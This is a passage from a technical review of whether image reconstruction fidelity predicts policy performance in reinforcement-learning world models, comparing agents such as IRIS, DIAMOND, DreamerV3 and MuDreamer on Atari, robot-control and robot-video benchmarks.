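The extra tokens sharpen the whole frame, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of small objects. More experience helped at least as much as more tokens. With 10 million steps instead of 100,000, IRIS scored 1,003 in Alien, 6,861 in Asterix and 922 in Bank Heist, all well above the 64-token results. Some of that gain may come from the autoencoder, which also had more frames to learn from.

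### Enemies that turn into rewards

*Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that small visual errors lower scores. It introduced DIAMOND, an agent with no compressed latent. DIAMOND's world model is a diffusion model that predicts the next frame from the last four frames and actions, starting with random noise and removing it in a few steps. The policy trains on the generated frames and plays on real ones. DIAMOND therefore tests whether better predicted images lead to better policies, and has little direct bearing on what a latent should contain.

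To compare image quality, Alonso and colleagues trained the world models of DIAMOND and IRIS on the same sets of 100,000 frames of expert play. In IRIS's version of Asterix, an enemy became a reward, then an enemy, then a reward again over consecutive frames. IRIS also drew the bricks and score in Breakout, and the small blue dots that the player collects in Road Runner, inconsistently from frame to frame. DIAMOND made none of these errors. Each error covers only a few pixels, but a policy trained in a world model where enemies turn into rewards may learn to run towards enemies.

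The scores come from a different experiment, the standard Atari 100k benchmark, in which each agent collected its own data. Alonso and colleagues single out the first three games in the table as needing small details. IRIS did better in the others.

| Game | IRIS | DIAMOND | STORM | EfficientZero | BBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 854 | 3,699 | 1,028 | 25,558 | 3,946 |
| Breakout | 83.7 | 132.5 | 15.9 | 414.1 | 370.6 |
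| Road Runner | 9,615 | 20,673 | 17,564 | 17,751 | 33,427 |
| Demon Attack | 2,034 | 288 | 165 | 13,004 | 13,341 |
| Battle Zone | 13,074 | 4,702 | 13,540 | 13,871 | 24,460 |
| Bank Heist | 53.1 | 19.7 | 641.2 | 351.0 | 732.9 |

DIAMOND's lead over IRIS in the first three games is large. It also scored higher in 18 of the 26 games, and its mean human-normalized score was 1.46, compared with 1.05 for IRIS. Alonso and colleagues attribute the improvement to the world model because the two agents learn their policies in similar ways.

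The other eight games don't fit the argument so well. In Demon Attack, a shooting game with small projectiles, IRIS scored seven times as much as DIAMOND. IRIS gained most from extra tokens in Bank Heist, so visual detail seems to matter in that game, but DIAMOND scored only 19.7, barely above random play at 14.2. The published side-by-side images come only from games that DIAMOND won, so it's impossible to tell whether DIAMOND's images also went wrong in the games it lost.

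Agents that never generate images can also do very well in these games. EfficientZero, which has no pixel decoder, scored three times as much as DIAMOND in Breakout, where the ball is tiny. BBF, which has no world model and learns directly from real frames, beat DIAMOND in all six games, including the three chosen to show the value of visual detail. Both agents use techniques that DIAMOND lacks, so these results don't isolate the effect of how images are represented, but they do show that other factors can raise scores more than image quality does in the games where detail matters most.

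An agent's other design choices can matter more than its pixel decoder. Drama (Wang, Dusparic and colleagues, 2024) is an agent with discrete latents, a pixel decoder and a sequence model called Mamba. With a world model of only 7 million parameters, it scored 1,632 in Asterix, nearly twice IRIS's score. Across all 26 games, its mean human-normalized score was 1.05, against 0.37 for a 12-million-parameter DreamerV3. Drama and DreamerV3 both train their latents to rebuild the frame, so the presence of a pixel loss can't explain the nearly threefold difference.

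One of DIAMOND's own experiments comes closer to changing only the images. Alonso and colleagues cut the number of denoising steps per frame from three to one in the ten games where DIAMOND did best. A model trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible next frames. In Boxing, the opponent's next move is uncertain, so a single step produces a blur between the opponent's possible positions, while three steps produce one of them.

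With one step, the mean normalized score over the ten games fell from 3.05 to 1.96. Seven scores went down, including Breakout (132.5 to 50.8), Boxing (86.9 to 41.9) and Road Runner (20,673 to 5,084). This is fairly good evidence that worse images can harm a policy that learns from them, although each one-step score comes from a single run. But Pong didn't change, and Asterix, where enemies flickered, rose from 3,699 to 6,687. Pixel error would have been a poor predictor of these drops, because in long generated sequences of Breakout, the average drift from the real frames looked similar with one step and with more.

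### Five agents with faulty models of Pong

Lu and colleagues, who froze the world models of five agents and trained new policies inside them, also examined what those models generate. They had a policy trained on real Pong, separately from the five agents, play inside each model. At every step, the policy chose an action based on the last generated frame, and the model produced the next one.

The table gives one example of an error in each model, along with the average returns of the original agent and of a new policy trained from scratch in the frozen model. The same kind of error could appear in several models.

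| Agent | Example of an error | Original agent | New policy in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | The ball disappears | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | The player's paddle disappears | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | The ball and paddle interact wrongly | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | The ball reverses direction for no reason | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | The model responds wrongly to actions | 18.7 | −21.0 |

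Four of the five agents play Pong very well, even though their models make obvious mistakes with the ball and paddles. A model that loses track of small objects therefore doesn't always lower the score of the agent that learned in it. These mistakes appeared when an outside policy played in the models. When Lu and colleagues let each agent's own policy play instead, the sequences looked consistent, probably because the model had learned from the situations that this policy creates.

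A policy that starts from scratch lacks this protection because it tries many actions that the original agent had stopped taking by the end of its training. Its returns were much lower in every model. The vanishing ball could explain this, but errors in the other models suggest that the game's dynamics and the response to actions also matter.

New policies also did worse in most Atari 100k games, but the drops don't follow object size in any obvious way, which makes small objects look less important. If losing small objects were the main cause, scores should drop especially far in ball games. Simulus's score fell only from 161.5 to 138.3 in Breakout, but from 8,220 to 0 in Kangaroo, where the characters are much larger than a ball. In Krull, the new policies of DreamerV3 and Simulus scored better. Each result comes from one training run, so the scores for individual games are noisy.

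### Adding a loss for the ball

Lu and colleagues also tried to repair the models by making the ball count for more during training. They used SAM2, a segmentation network, to find the ball in each recorded frame, and added a second image loss for those pixels alone:

$$L_{\text{ball}} = \frac{\sum_p m_p\,(x_p - \hat{x}_p)^2}{\max\big(1, \sum_p m_p\big)},$$

where $m_p$ is 1 for the ball's pixels and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by the number of ball pixels makes the loss independent of the ball's size. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much it contributes. For DreamerV3, Lu and colleagues also multiply it by 12,288, the number of values in a frame, because that agent's ordinary image loss is a sum. If the ball covers two pixels, then a $\lambda$ of 0.1 adds about 205 to each ball value's ordinary weight of 1.

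They trained each of the five world models with and without the extra loss on the same 100,000 steps of Pong, recorded from their DIAMOND agent. They trained each version three times. Then they froze the models and trained a new policy in each with the same learning method, giving the policy only the generated images. A missing ball should matter most in this setting.

| World model | Without the ball loss | With the ball loss | Gain | Gain on a second recording, same $\lambda$ |
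|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 ± 3.2 | −13.4 ± 1.7 | 5.8 | −1.6 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 ± 4.5 | −1.0 ± 4.2 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 ± 0.9 | −8.3 ± 10.5 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Simulus | −16.8 ± 3.8 | −5.1 ± 5.7 | 11.7 | 1.8 |
| STORM | −21.0 ± 0.0 | −21.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gains of 5.8 to 12.0 points in four of the five models are weaker evidence than they appear that losing small objects lowers scores. Lu and colleagues tried three values of $\lambda$ for each model, and the table reports the highest of the three returns. With only three runs per setting and such large spreads, the best of three settings will often beat a single baseline by luck.

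The last column gives a fairer check by applying the values of $\lambda$ chosen on the first recording to a second one, from their STORM agent. The gains almost vanish, and DreamerV3 does slightly worse than without the ball loss. Each of the four models still improved on the second recording at some value of $\lambda$, but usually not the one chosen on the first. Across both recordings and the four models that responded, 12 of the 24 settings beat the baseline and 11 fell below it.

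Which recorded games the model learned from often mattered more than the ball loss. Without that loss, Simulus had a return of −16.8 when it learned from DIAMOND's games and 1.0 when it learned from STORM's. This 17.8-point difference is larger than any gain in the table.

The generated sequences improved in only some of the models. The ball's movement became visibly more realistic in DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER. Simulus's returns improved without a clear change in its sequences. Its image tokenizer and dynamics model train separately, and only the tokenizer received the ball loss. STORM still responded badly to actions, a problem that drawing the ball more accurately doesn't address.

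Even the best policy with a ball loss averaged 2.8, far below the maximum of 21. Lu and colleagues tested the loss only in Pong and didn't add it to the normal training of a complete agent. The experiment can't show whether DreamerV3, whose ordinary policy acts on latents, would play Pong better if its decoder reconstructed the ball more accurately.

### Why strong agents can learn in weak models

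Lu and colleagues tested whether a steady flow of new data keeps a weak world model useful. They trained each agent for one and a half times the normal period and stopped updating its world model partway through. The agent kept collecting real data, and its policy kept learning inside the frozen model.

The effect of stopping the model's learning at the end of the normal period varied a lot between agents. DIAMOND finished at 20.8 when the model kept learning and 11.4 when it stopped. TWISTER's score fell from 21.0 to 8.8, while Simulus's rose from 14.8 to 18.9. STORM's existing policy still scored 20.0 after further training in a frozen model, but a new policy trained from scratch in a frozen STORM model scored −21.0.

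STORM's model was thus good enough for a policy that could already play, but much too poor to train a new one from scratch. The experienced policy mostly visits familiar situations, and its imagined sequences start from recent real frames. A missing ball or a wrong response to an action probably does less harm in those conditions, although this experiment doesn't track individual errors. The timing also matters, since STORM did much worse when Lu and colleagues froze its model earlier, with a return of −7.2 when they froze it halfway through training.

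### Models that keep the small objects

*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) shows that an untrained agent can learn from a frozen model. A single VAE compresses frames from all 26 Atari 100k games into latents of 512 numbers. Its loss combines squared error with a perceptual term that compares features from an image-recognition network. The reconstructions keep the small eggs in Alien and the exact positions of the broken bricks in Breakout. They also preserve the difference between objects to collect and objects to avoid in Asterix, which IRIS lost.

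Kim trained an expert policy for each game on up to about 100 million real steps, then recorded 100,000 steps of its play. The actions were mostly random at first and gradually followed the expert policy more closely. By the 10,000th step, about a fifth of them were random. The recordings therefore include both skilled play and the kinds of mistakes a new policy is likely to make inside the model. Separate networks learned to predict rewards and when episodes end.

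Policies trained entirely inside these fixed models recovered a median of 77% of the expert's advantage over random play, and in Amidar, Gopher and Seaquest they beat the expert. These results are much better than those from the frozen models of Lu and colleagues, but the two studies differ in so many ways that small objects can't explain the whole difference. The recordings probably matter a great deal, as they did for Simulus in Pong. Errors in predicted rewards also matter, since policies tended to score higher in games where the reward network was more accurate (rank correlation 0.41).

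Kim mainly studied how the size of the transformer that predicts the latents affects the results. Its depth ranged from 2 to 96 layers, or about 6 million to 300 million parameters. In 12 games, larger models predicted held-out sequences better across the whole range. In six others, including Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, predictions got worse beyond a certain size, and in six more, size made little difference. In Pong and Qbert, predictions got worse and then better again as the models grew. A single transformer trained on all 26 games did not get worse with extra size, though it predicted each game less accurately than a transformer of the same depth trained only on that game.

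The differences also appeared in the policies in three of the four games that Kim checked, with 16 trials for each model. A 12-layer model led to better policies than a larger one in Amidar and Qbert, and a 48-layer model led to better policies than a 24-layer one in Demon Attack. Kung-Fu Master showed no difference. Every model used the same VAE, so which objects the encoder kept cannot explain these gaps.

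Predictions can still go wrong in Breakout, even though the VAE preserves the bricks and the ball moves by simple rules, because a slight error in the ball's predicted angle grows with every bounce. Kim suggests that larger models memorised particular paths of the ball in the recordings instead of learning how it bounces.

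## Whether fidelity scores rank models by the policies they support

Testing whether pixel fidelity ranks world models correctly requires a group of models, each with a fidelity score and a measure of how well an agent does with it. DIAMOND's lead over IRIS involves only two agents, and Dreamer's gradient ablations compare agents with and without a pixel loss, so neither shows whether fidelity can rank a whole group.

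Several studies measure both fidelity and policy performance on the same models, and their results conflict. Much of the conflict comes from which models they compare, because fidelity and performance are often related differently among versions of one design than across different designs.

### Rankings within one design and across designs

The table gives invented figures for two designs, A and B. Each has three versions that differ only in how long they trained.

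| Invented model | PSNR (dB) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A, short training | 30 | 300 |
| A, medium training | 32 | 350 |
| A, long training | 34 | 400 |
| B, short training | 24 | 600 |
| B, medium training | 26 | 650 |
| B, long training | 28 | 700 |

Within each design, every extra decibel goes with 25 more points of return, and PSNR puts the three versions in exactly the right order. Across all six models it points the wrong way. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For $n$ models it is

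$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank by PSNR and its rank by return. Every model in the table is three places apart in the two rankings, so $\rho = 1 - (6 \times 54)/(6 \times 35) = -0.54$. Choosing the model with the highest PSNR would give a return of 400 when 700 was available.

These returns follow the formula $R = \alpha + 25F$, where $F$ is the PSNR and $\alpha$ is −450 for design A and 0 for design B. The constant $\alpha$ stands for everything else about a design that affects its return, such as its memory, its reward predictor and how easily a policy can learn from its latent. A line fitted through all six points has a slope that is a weighted average of two others. One is the slope within the designs, 25 points per decibel. The other is the slope between the designs' averages, where B scores 300 points more with 6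 dB less, or −50 points per decibel. The weights are the shares of the variation in PSNR that lie within and between designs:

$$\tfrac{16}{70} \times 25 + \tfrac{54}{70} \times (-50) \approx -33.$$

The correlation between fidelity scores and policy performance within a design matters for choosing a checkpoint from one training run, while choosing between an autoencoder and a JEPA depends on the correlation across designs. Evidence for either correlation is only weak evidence for the other.

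### Four reconstructions of a mug

The clearest positive result comes from versions of a single design. In *Reinforcement Learning with Neural Radiance Fields*, Driess, Schubert and colleagues (2022) trained an encoder with a neural radiance field, or NeRF, as the decoder. A NeRF is a network that takes a point in three-dimensional space and outputs a colour and a density. Adding these up along each pixel's line of sight gives the view from any camera. The encoder receives images from four cameras, with object masks, and compresses each object into 64 numbers. After training both networks on squared error, the team froze the encoder and trained a policy on its latents.

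In one of their tasks, the agent has to hang a mug on a hook. The shapes of both vary, the hook only just fits through many of the handles, and the agent earns a reward only if the mug would stay up when released. To test the effect of reconstruction quality, the team varied only how long the autoencoder trained. After 10 passes through the data, the decoder didn't draw the handle properly. After 30 it drew the same average handle on every mug, after 100 it drew roughly the right one, and after 405 the handle was precise. The policy's final success rate rose with reconstruction quality. Even with the least accurate latent, the policy sometimes succeeded, because some handles are wide enough to hook without knowing their exact shape.

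This experiment is good evidence that reconstruction quality can rank versions of one model, but its setting favours that result. The masks removed the background from the images, so the loss covered only the objects. The handle was the last part of the image to improve and also the part the policy needed most. The experiment is therefore close to a test of fidelity on task-relevant pixels. It covers four networks and one task, and longer training may have improved the latent in ways that aren't visible in the images.

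A failure on another task fits the same explanation. When the team used a single latent for the whole scene instead of one per object, the agent still outperformed every baseline without a NeRF decoder at hanging mugs and pushing boxes, but it learned almost nothing about opening a door. The decoder never learned to draw the small red pusher that the agent moves, so the latent probably didn't contain the pusher's position.

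Accurate information was not enough by itself, though. In the tasks with varying shapes, policies also did better with the NeRF latents than with exact three-dimensional keypoints that experts had placed on the objects. The keypoints contained what the task needed, but the policies learned more slowly from them.

### Five designs on the same recorded data

In *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*, Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020) compared five model designs. They used the same planner for all five, a search over action sequences like PlaNet's, and trained no policy network. They measured usefulness by the score on seven DeepMind Control tasks with images as input. One design predicts only rewards. The other four also predict images, and differ in whether the model computes the next step from its latent or from its last predicted image, and in what it predicts the reward from.

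When each agent collected its own data, the design that predicts only rewards consistently did worse than the others. The team then pooled the data from all the agents and trained every design on the same 1.25 million samples per task. The table shows the scores out of 1,000. Each is the 90th percentile of 100 test episodes, averaged over three runs.

| Next step computed from | Reward read from | Average of seven tasks | Cart-pole, swing up | Ball in cup, catch |
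|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image prediction | Model's internal state | 477 | 258 | 985 |
| Predicted image | Predicted image | 682 | 685 | 910 |
| Predicted image | Latent | 677 | 406 | 949 |
| Latent | Latent | 625 | 413 | 996 |
| Latent | Predicted image | 506 | 281 | 932 |

Accuracy in predicting images correlated more strongly with the task score than accuracy in predicting rewards did. This is surprising because the planner only adds up predicted rewards and doesn't use the images. The result supports the idea that pixels are a good training signal even when the decoder's output isn't used.

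The result gives weaker support for ranking models by fidelity. The design in the last row also predicts images, but on average it scored only about 30 points more than the one that predicts rewards alone. With the data held fixed, models that fitted it better usually scored higher, but they were often not the models that did best when each agent had to explore for itself. An agent's model also affects which situations it visits, and a fidelity score on a fixed set of recordings can't measure that effect.

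Babaeizadeh and colleagues also ran the planner with the real simulator in place of a learned model. The simulator makes no prediction errors, yet planning with one of the learned models worked better for balancing the cart-pole. The planner plans only a short way ahead, so perfect predictions don't guarantee the best plan. No fidelity score could have correctly ranked the simulator and that model by their performance on this task.

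### Video models for robots

In *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction*, Tian, Finn and Wu (2023) used video prediction models to plan robot movements in two simulated environments with 13 categories of task. They found that pixel and perceptual metrics can correlate poorly with planning success. When they compared five existing models, larger models and more data helped to some degree, and better handling of uncertainty might also help. Their benchmark instead scores a video model by the tasks it can plan, but this takes more computing than an image metric and the benchmark covers only robot manipulation.

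Two studies from 2026 extend the comparison to the large pretrained encoders that robot researchers now use. Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, defined usefulness as how well a small probe could predict the robot's action from an encoder's features. An action is seven numbers, for movement, rotation and the gripper. The score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (a - \hat{a})^2}{\sum (a - \bar{a})^2},$$

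where $a$ is the true action, $\hat{a}$ the prediction and $\bar{a}$ the average action. Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

The team first fine-tuned most of the encoders to predict actions. To measure the fidelity of encoders that have no decoder, they froze each one and trained a 17-million-parameter decoder on it. Five checkpoints had almost the same PSNR, between 19.96 and 20.63 dB, but their $R^2$ ranged from 0.16 for Web-DINO, trained on still images, to 0.84 for V-JEPA 2, trained by latent prediction on video. The three models with the highest PSNR, two reconstruction autoencoders and a diffusion model that receives the robot's actions as input, had an $R^2$ of zero or below.

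These checkpoints differ in training data, architecture and size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pixel fidelity. The probe may also put autoencoders at a disadvantage because it uses the average of an encoder's features over all positions in the image. Each cell in an autoencoder's latent grid mostly describes its own patch, so averaging probably removes much of the information about where the gripper is. The absolute scores also depend heavily on which tasks are tested. Before fine-tuning, V-JEPA 2 had an $R^2$ of 0.45 on the 4 held-out tasks used in the main test, but about zero on all 26.

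Yeom and colleagues also varied the weight of an extra action-prediction loss within a single diffusion model. Across nine weights, the rank correlation between PSNR and $R^2$ works out at 0.82, so PSNR ranks versions of this model fairly well. The correlation is high mainly because large weights lowered both measures. At a weight of 10, the PSNR of predicted video fell from 19.2 to 10.6 dB and $R^2$ from 0.43 to 0.15. At a weight of 0.01, $R^2$ rose to 0.60 while PSNR fell by 0.1 dB. The version with the highest PSNR ranked only fifth by $R^2$.

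Predicting actions from a latent is different from acting well, so the team also fine-tuned an existing robot policy, π0.5, with an extra loss that used features from a frozen encoder as a target. The table shows the policy's success rates on test tasks that differ from its training tasks and on the subset where objects had moved to new positions.

| Source of the extra target | $R^2$ of the encoder | All changed tasks | Objects moved |
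|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 68.7% | 8% |
| Diffusion model, fine-tuned on actions | 0.57 | 69.0% | 24% |
| V-JEPA 2, fine-tuned on actions | 0.84 | 67.5% | 23% |
| Web-DINO, as released | −0.01 | 65.0% | 14% |
| Untrained encoder | | 67.6% | 14% |

The gains on moved objects are large, but a second run with the diffusion model gave 18% on moved objects and only 65.1% overall. The encoder with the highest $R^2$ did no better overall than an untrained one. The extra loss differed in form for V-JEPA 2 and Web-DINO, and most rows come from a single run, so the test is too weak to show that $R^2$ is useless. But it also doesn't show that action recovery is linked to policy success.

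### Six encoders in one robot world model

Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, controlled the comparison more tightly. They trained the same diffusion model on the same set of about 60,000 real robot demonstrations, changing only the encoder, its decoder and an optional step that compresses the latent. Three encoders come from autoencoders trained to reconstruct images. The other three, V-JEPA 2.1, Web-DINO and SigLIP 2, are what the team calls semantic encoders, which learned to represent the content of images or videos.

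Usefulness here is the success rate of a fixed robot policy, OpenVLA, acting inside each world model, with 8 attempts at each of 20 tasks. An attempt counted as a success if two vision-language models both judged from the video that the robot had done the task. The table compares success with the PSNR of reconstructed real frames and with rollout PSNR, which is measured on frames the world model predicted. The small and large models differ in the size of the diffusion network.

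| Encoder | Reconstruction PSNR | Rollout PSNR, small | Success, small | Rollout PSNR, large | Success, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 34.1 | 17.4 | 16.9% | 18.4 | 35.0% |
| VA-VAE | 30.2 | 17.0 | 17.5% | | |
| Cosmos | 27.0 | 17.0 | 24.4% | 18.0 | 40.6% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 29.2 | 18.1 | 34.4% | 18.5 | 35.0% |
| Web-DINO | 28.3 | 17.4 | 21.2% | 17.7 | 32.5% |
| SigLIP 2 | 26.8 | 17.5 | 32.5% | 17.9 | 35.6% |

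In the small models, reconstruction PSNR ranks the encoders badly. The VAE reconstructs real frames best but has the lowest success rate, and the rank correlation between reconstruction PSNR and success rate is −0.66 over the six encoders. Rollout PSNR ranks them better, with a correlation of 0.49. With only six encoders, either correlation could be due to chance, but the difference between them is a reason not to judge a world model by how well it reconstructs frames it has just seen. As a group, the semantic encoders had a success rate 9.8 points higher than the reconstruction encoders, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 17.7. Compressing the semantic latents raised the best small-model result to 36.2%.

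The advantage disappeared in the large models. Cosmos, a reconstruction encoder, had the highest success rate of all. Nilaksh and colleagues attribute this to the sharper images from larger models, which help because OpenVLA acts on decoded frames. The large models' success rates range from 32.5% to 40.6%, with standard errors of almost 4 points, so their order is uncertain.

Their figures also contain a real example of the pattern in the invented table. The team trained eight encoder versions, counting the compressed ones, at both sizes. In all eight, the larger model had a higher rollout PSNR and a higher success rate, although V-JEPA 2.1's success rate rose by under a point. But among the eight large models, the rank correlation between rollout PSNR and success is only about 0.1. Model size alone could explain much of the agreement within each encoder, as with the larger versions of DreamerV3.

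The ranking also depends on the measure of usefulness. In another test, a planner used the world model to search for the action that would lead from one recorded frame to the next. The reconstruction encoders did worse here at both sizes. Larger models produced better images but usually did slightly worse than small ones. The search starts from the true action, so the test measures how far the model pulls the planner away from that action, not whether the planner could find it unaided.

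Success inside a world model is an imperfect measure as well. Nilaksh and colleagues counted how often the policy succeeded there, but didn't compare this with its success rate on a real robot. A model in which objects are unrealistically easy to manipulate could therefore score well. The two judges also disagreed on difficult tasks. When the policy tried to pour almonds into a pot in the large model with compressed SigLIP 2 latents, one judge counted 8 successes out of 8 and the other counted 2.

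The study does help to interpret the negative scores for autoencoders in the probe experiment. Both teams tested the same Cosmos autoencoder, but Nilaksh and colleagues gave their probe the whole grid of features instead of the average. Its predicted actions had a correlation of 0.63 with the true ones, against 0.83 for V-JEPA 2.1. They used a different robot dataset and score, so the two teams' figures aren't directly comparable. V-JEPA still scored higher, but the autoencoder's latent evidently contains a good deal of information about actions.

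### Errors in predicting rewards and latents

If pixel error ranks models unreliably, another measure that takes little compute might do better. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two candidates. The team took DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, a planning agent without a decoder, replaced most of each agent's encoder with frozen pretrained networks, and trained the agents on ten tasks. Encoders trained from scratch usually did as well as the pretrained ones or better, even when those were autoencoders that the team had trained on images from the same tasks.

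To find out why, they trained agents on a pendulum task and measured the models' errors on 200 recorded episodes. Error in predicting the next latent correlated only weakly with performance (−0.22, $p = 0.4$). Error in predicting rewards had a correlation of −0.66 ($p = 0.004$), so agents with more accurate reward predictions tended to do better. The team suspects that the pretrained features lack information the reward depends on.

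The 2024 experiment may not contradict the finding of Babaeizadeh and colleagues that image accuracy mattered more than reward accuracy, because it measured errors in latents rather than images and most of its encoders were frozen. Unlike an encoder that learns from images, a frozen one can't adapt to capture what the reward depends on, so reward error is more likely to reveal differences between frozen encoders. The correlations are also rough, since they relate errors on one task to performance over a wider set. One encoder, pretrained to segment images, predicted rewards accurately and still performed poorly.

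Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, tested latent prediction error within a single design, LeWorldModel, the decoder-free model from the collapse experiments. Latent scales differ between models, so raw errors aren't comparable. They therefore trained a small network to estimate physical quantities, such as positions and angles, from the latents of real frames, then froze it and applied it to predicted latents to measure the error in physical terms. In three separate runs, they trained the released model for five more epochs and tested planning after each epoch.

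The table shows results for PushT, a task that requires pushing a block to a goal. The last column covers starting positions that were rare in the training data.

| Extra epochs | Change in prediction error | Planning success | Success from rare positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | −32.0% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | −36.8% | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | −37.9% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | −39.3% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
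| 5 | −39.7% | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first epoch improved both prediction and planning. After that, prediction error kept falling in every run, but planning success stayed flat. Over the 15 checkpoints from epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. Including the starting model changes it to −0.88, entirely because of the improvement in the first epoch. Fidelity can therefore correlate strongly with success over a wide range of models without helping to choose among the good ones.

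Success from rare positions began at 80% and still didn't improve after the first epoch, which is evidence against the objection that the agent was already too close to the maximum to improve. However, the later epochs cover a narrow range, only about a fifth of the total improvement in prediction, and the planning test can't detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 points.

In Cheung and He's experiments, the size of the improvement in prediction did not predict the size of the gain in planning. Further training cut the prediction error by 93% in a navigation task but lowered planning success by 0.7 points. In PushT, the error fell by 40% and success rose by 4.9 points. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, the error barely changed and success rose by 1.1 points, but the unmodified model's success rate there ranged from 58% to 84% depending only on the random seed of the test. Cheung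 and He tested only one small model, and they measured errors in latent prediction, so their result applies to pixel fidelity only by analogy.

### Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss

Even within one design, the relation between loss and return can change from one training run to the next. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained a model similar to Dreamer's RSSM on 872 episodes of people playing LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game. The model learned to predict rewards and to reconstruct observations, which were 8 numbers instead of images. A planner then used the model to search 25 steps ahead. Smolyanskiy and Shock saved 100 checkpoints per run and tested each one in the real game.

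In one run, the planner's average return rose to 153 around epoch 310 and then collapsed after epoch 380. The validation loss, the error on recorded episodes held out from training, kept improving throughout, so picking the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have selected a model that no longer worked. Five of eight runs with the same code and data but different random seeds collapsed. With one seed, the same configuration ended with an average return of −32 on one type of graphics card and 158 on another. In a comparison of five runs, the run with the worst late validation loss had by far the best return, 189.

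Smolyanskiy and Shock then looked for a measure that could detect a collapse without playing the game. They summarised 27 measures of the models in four ways each and compared the resulting 108 candidates with the returns of 17 runs. With so many candidates, some will correlate strongly with the returns by luck, so they calculated how strong the best correlation would be if the returns were shuffled at random. None of the 108 passed this test. The best had a rank correlation of 0.82 in the original runs, but in 12 new runs its correlations with two measures of collapse were −0.17 and −0.09.

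Their own earlier claim failed in the same way. The first version of the paper proposed choosing checkpoints by a measure of how much of the reward prediction depends on things the agent can observe. The measure's correlation with return was −0.71 in the single run they had studied, but it ranged from −0.55 to 0.79 in other runs, and they withdrew the claim.

One likely reason for the failures is that the return in LunarLander depends heavily on rare events. A crash subtracts 100 points. The model predicted about −80 for a crash it had just observed, but only −7 to −10 when predicting the same crash 25 steps ahead. Crashes are so rare in the recorded data that they hardly affect an average error. The return also depends on hundreds of steps under the planner's own actions, whereas all 108 candidates measured the model on recorded states or on short predictions that started from them. None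 of the eight runs collapsed in Reacher, a simpler task where the current observation and action almost fully determine the reward. For tasks like LunarLander, Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend reserving a small number of real episodes to test the checkpoints directly.

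## How distractors, rewards and the use of the latent change the result

Blocking the image gradients left DreamerV2 barely better than random play on Atari, but MuDreamer roughly matched DreamerV3 on robot control without any pixel loss. Results like these conflict partly because the test conditions differ. Studies vary in whether backgrounds are plain or busy, whether rewards arrive at every step or almost never, whether the agent knows its task while learning the latent, and whether a planner or a policy network then uses the latent. Each of these conditions can change which of two agents does better.

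### Moving backgrounds

The DeepMind Control tasks normally show a simulated robot against a plain, static background. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* replaced this background in six tasks with videos filmed from moving cars. It compared Dreamer with the paper's own simple agent, which has no decoder and adds two losses to soft actor-critic, one for predicting the next latent and one for predicting the reward.

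Dreamer did well with plain backgrounds, but with video backgrounds it scored below the simple agent on most tasks and failed on some. The researchers argue that when the background is hard to model, reconstruction can make training diverge so badly that the agent learns nothing. When they added a decoder to the simple agent, its performance fell. This test isolates the effect of the pixel loss better than the comparison with Dreamer does. The agent did better when the decoder had to draw only the robot on a black background, although it still failed on a reaching task. Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), which models the background separately, scored moderately higher than Dreamer but much lower than the simple agent. The researchers copied TIA's scores from its original publication, so that comparison is loose.

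Burchi and Timofte give exact scores for 20 tasks with driving videos, using different videos for training and testing and three runs per task.

| Task | Random play | DreamerV3, plain | DreamerV3, video | MuDreamer, plain | MuDreamer, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, catch | 32 | 957 | 28 | 931 | 905 |
| Walker, walk | 37 | 956 | 165 | 950 | 759 |
| Reacher, easy | 53 | 899 | 154 | 907 | 914 |
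| Reacher, hard | 7 | 499 | 11 | 733 | 14 |
| Mean of 20 tasks | 48 | 740 | 84 | 785 | 517 |

With video backgrounds, DreamerV3 kept about 5% of its advantage over random play, and MuDreamer kept about 64%. DreamerV3's plain-background scores come from its original paper and the others from Burchi and Timofte's implementation, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Two other decoder-free agents, DreamerPro and TPC, averaged 445 and 373 with video backgrounds.

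DreamerV3's decoder reconstructed the background in detail but left out the robot's body. MuDreamer's decoder, whose gradients never reach the latent, reconstructed the body in front of a blurred or single-coloured background. Burchi and Timofte give no PSNR for these images, but the background fills most of the frame, so a whole-frame score would probably favour DreamerV3, even though its policy is much worse.

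Removing the decoder wasn't enough for every task. MuDreamer's score fell from 733 to 14 on the harder reaching task, which has a smaller target.

A moving background makes the latent's capacity scarce, even if it isn't scarce in a clean scene. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) uses a 12-million-parameter DreamerV3 for robot control. The random part of that model's latent has 32 variables with 16 possible values each, so it can take in at most $32 \times \log_2 16 = 128$ bits from each new frame, or one bit for every 96 colour values. A static background needs almost none of these bits, but a driving video in the background changes everywhere at every step, and the pixel loss rewards the encoder for using bits on it.

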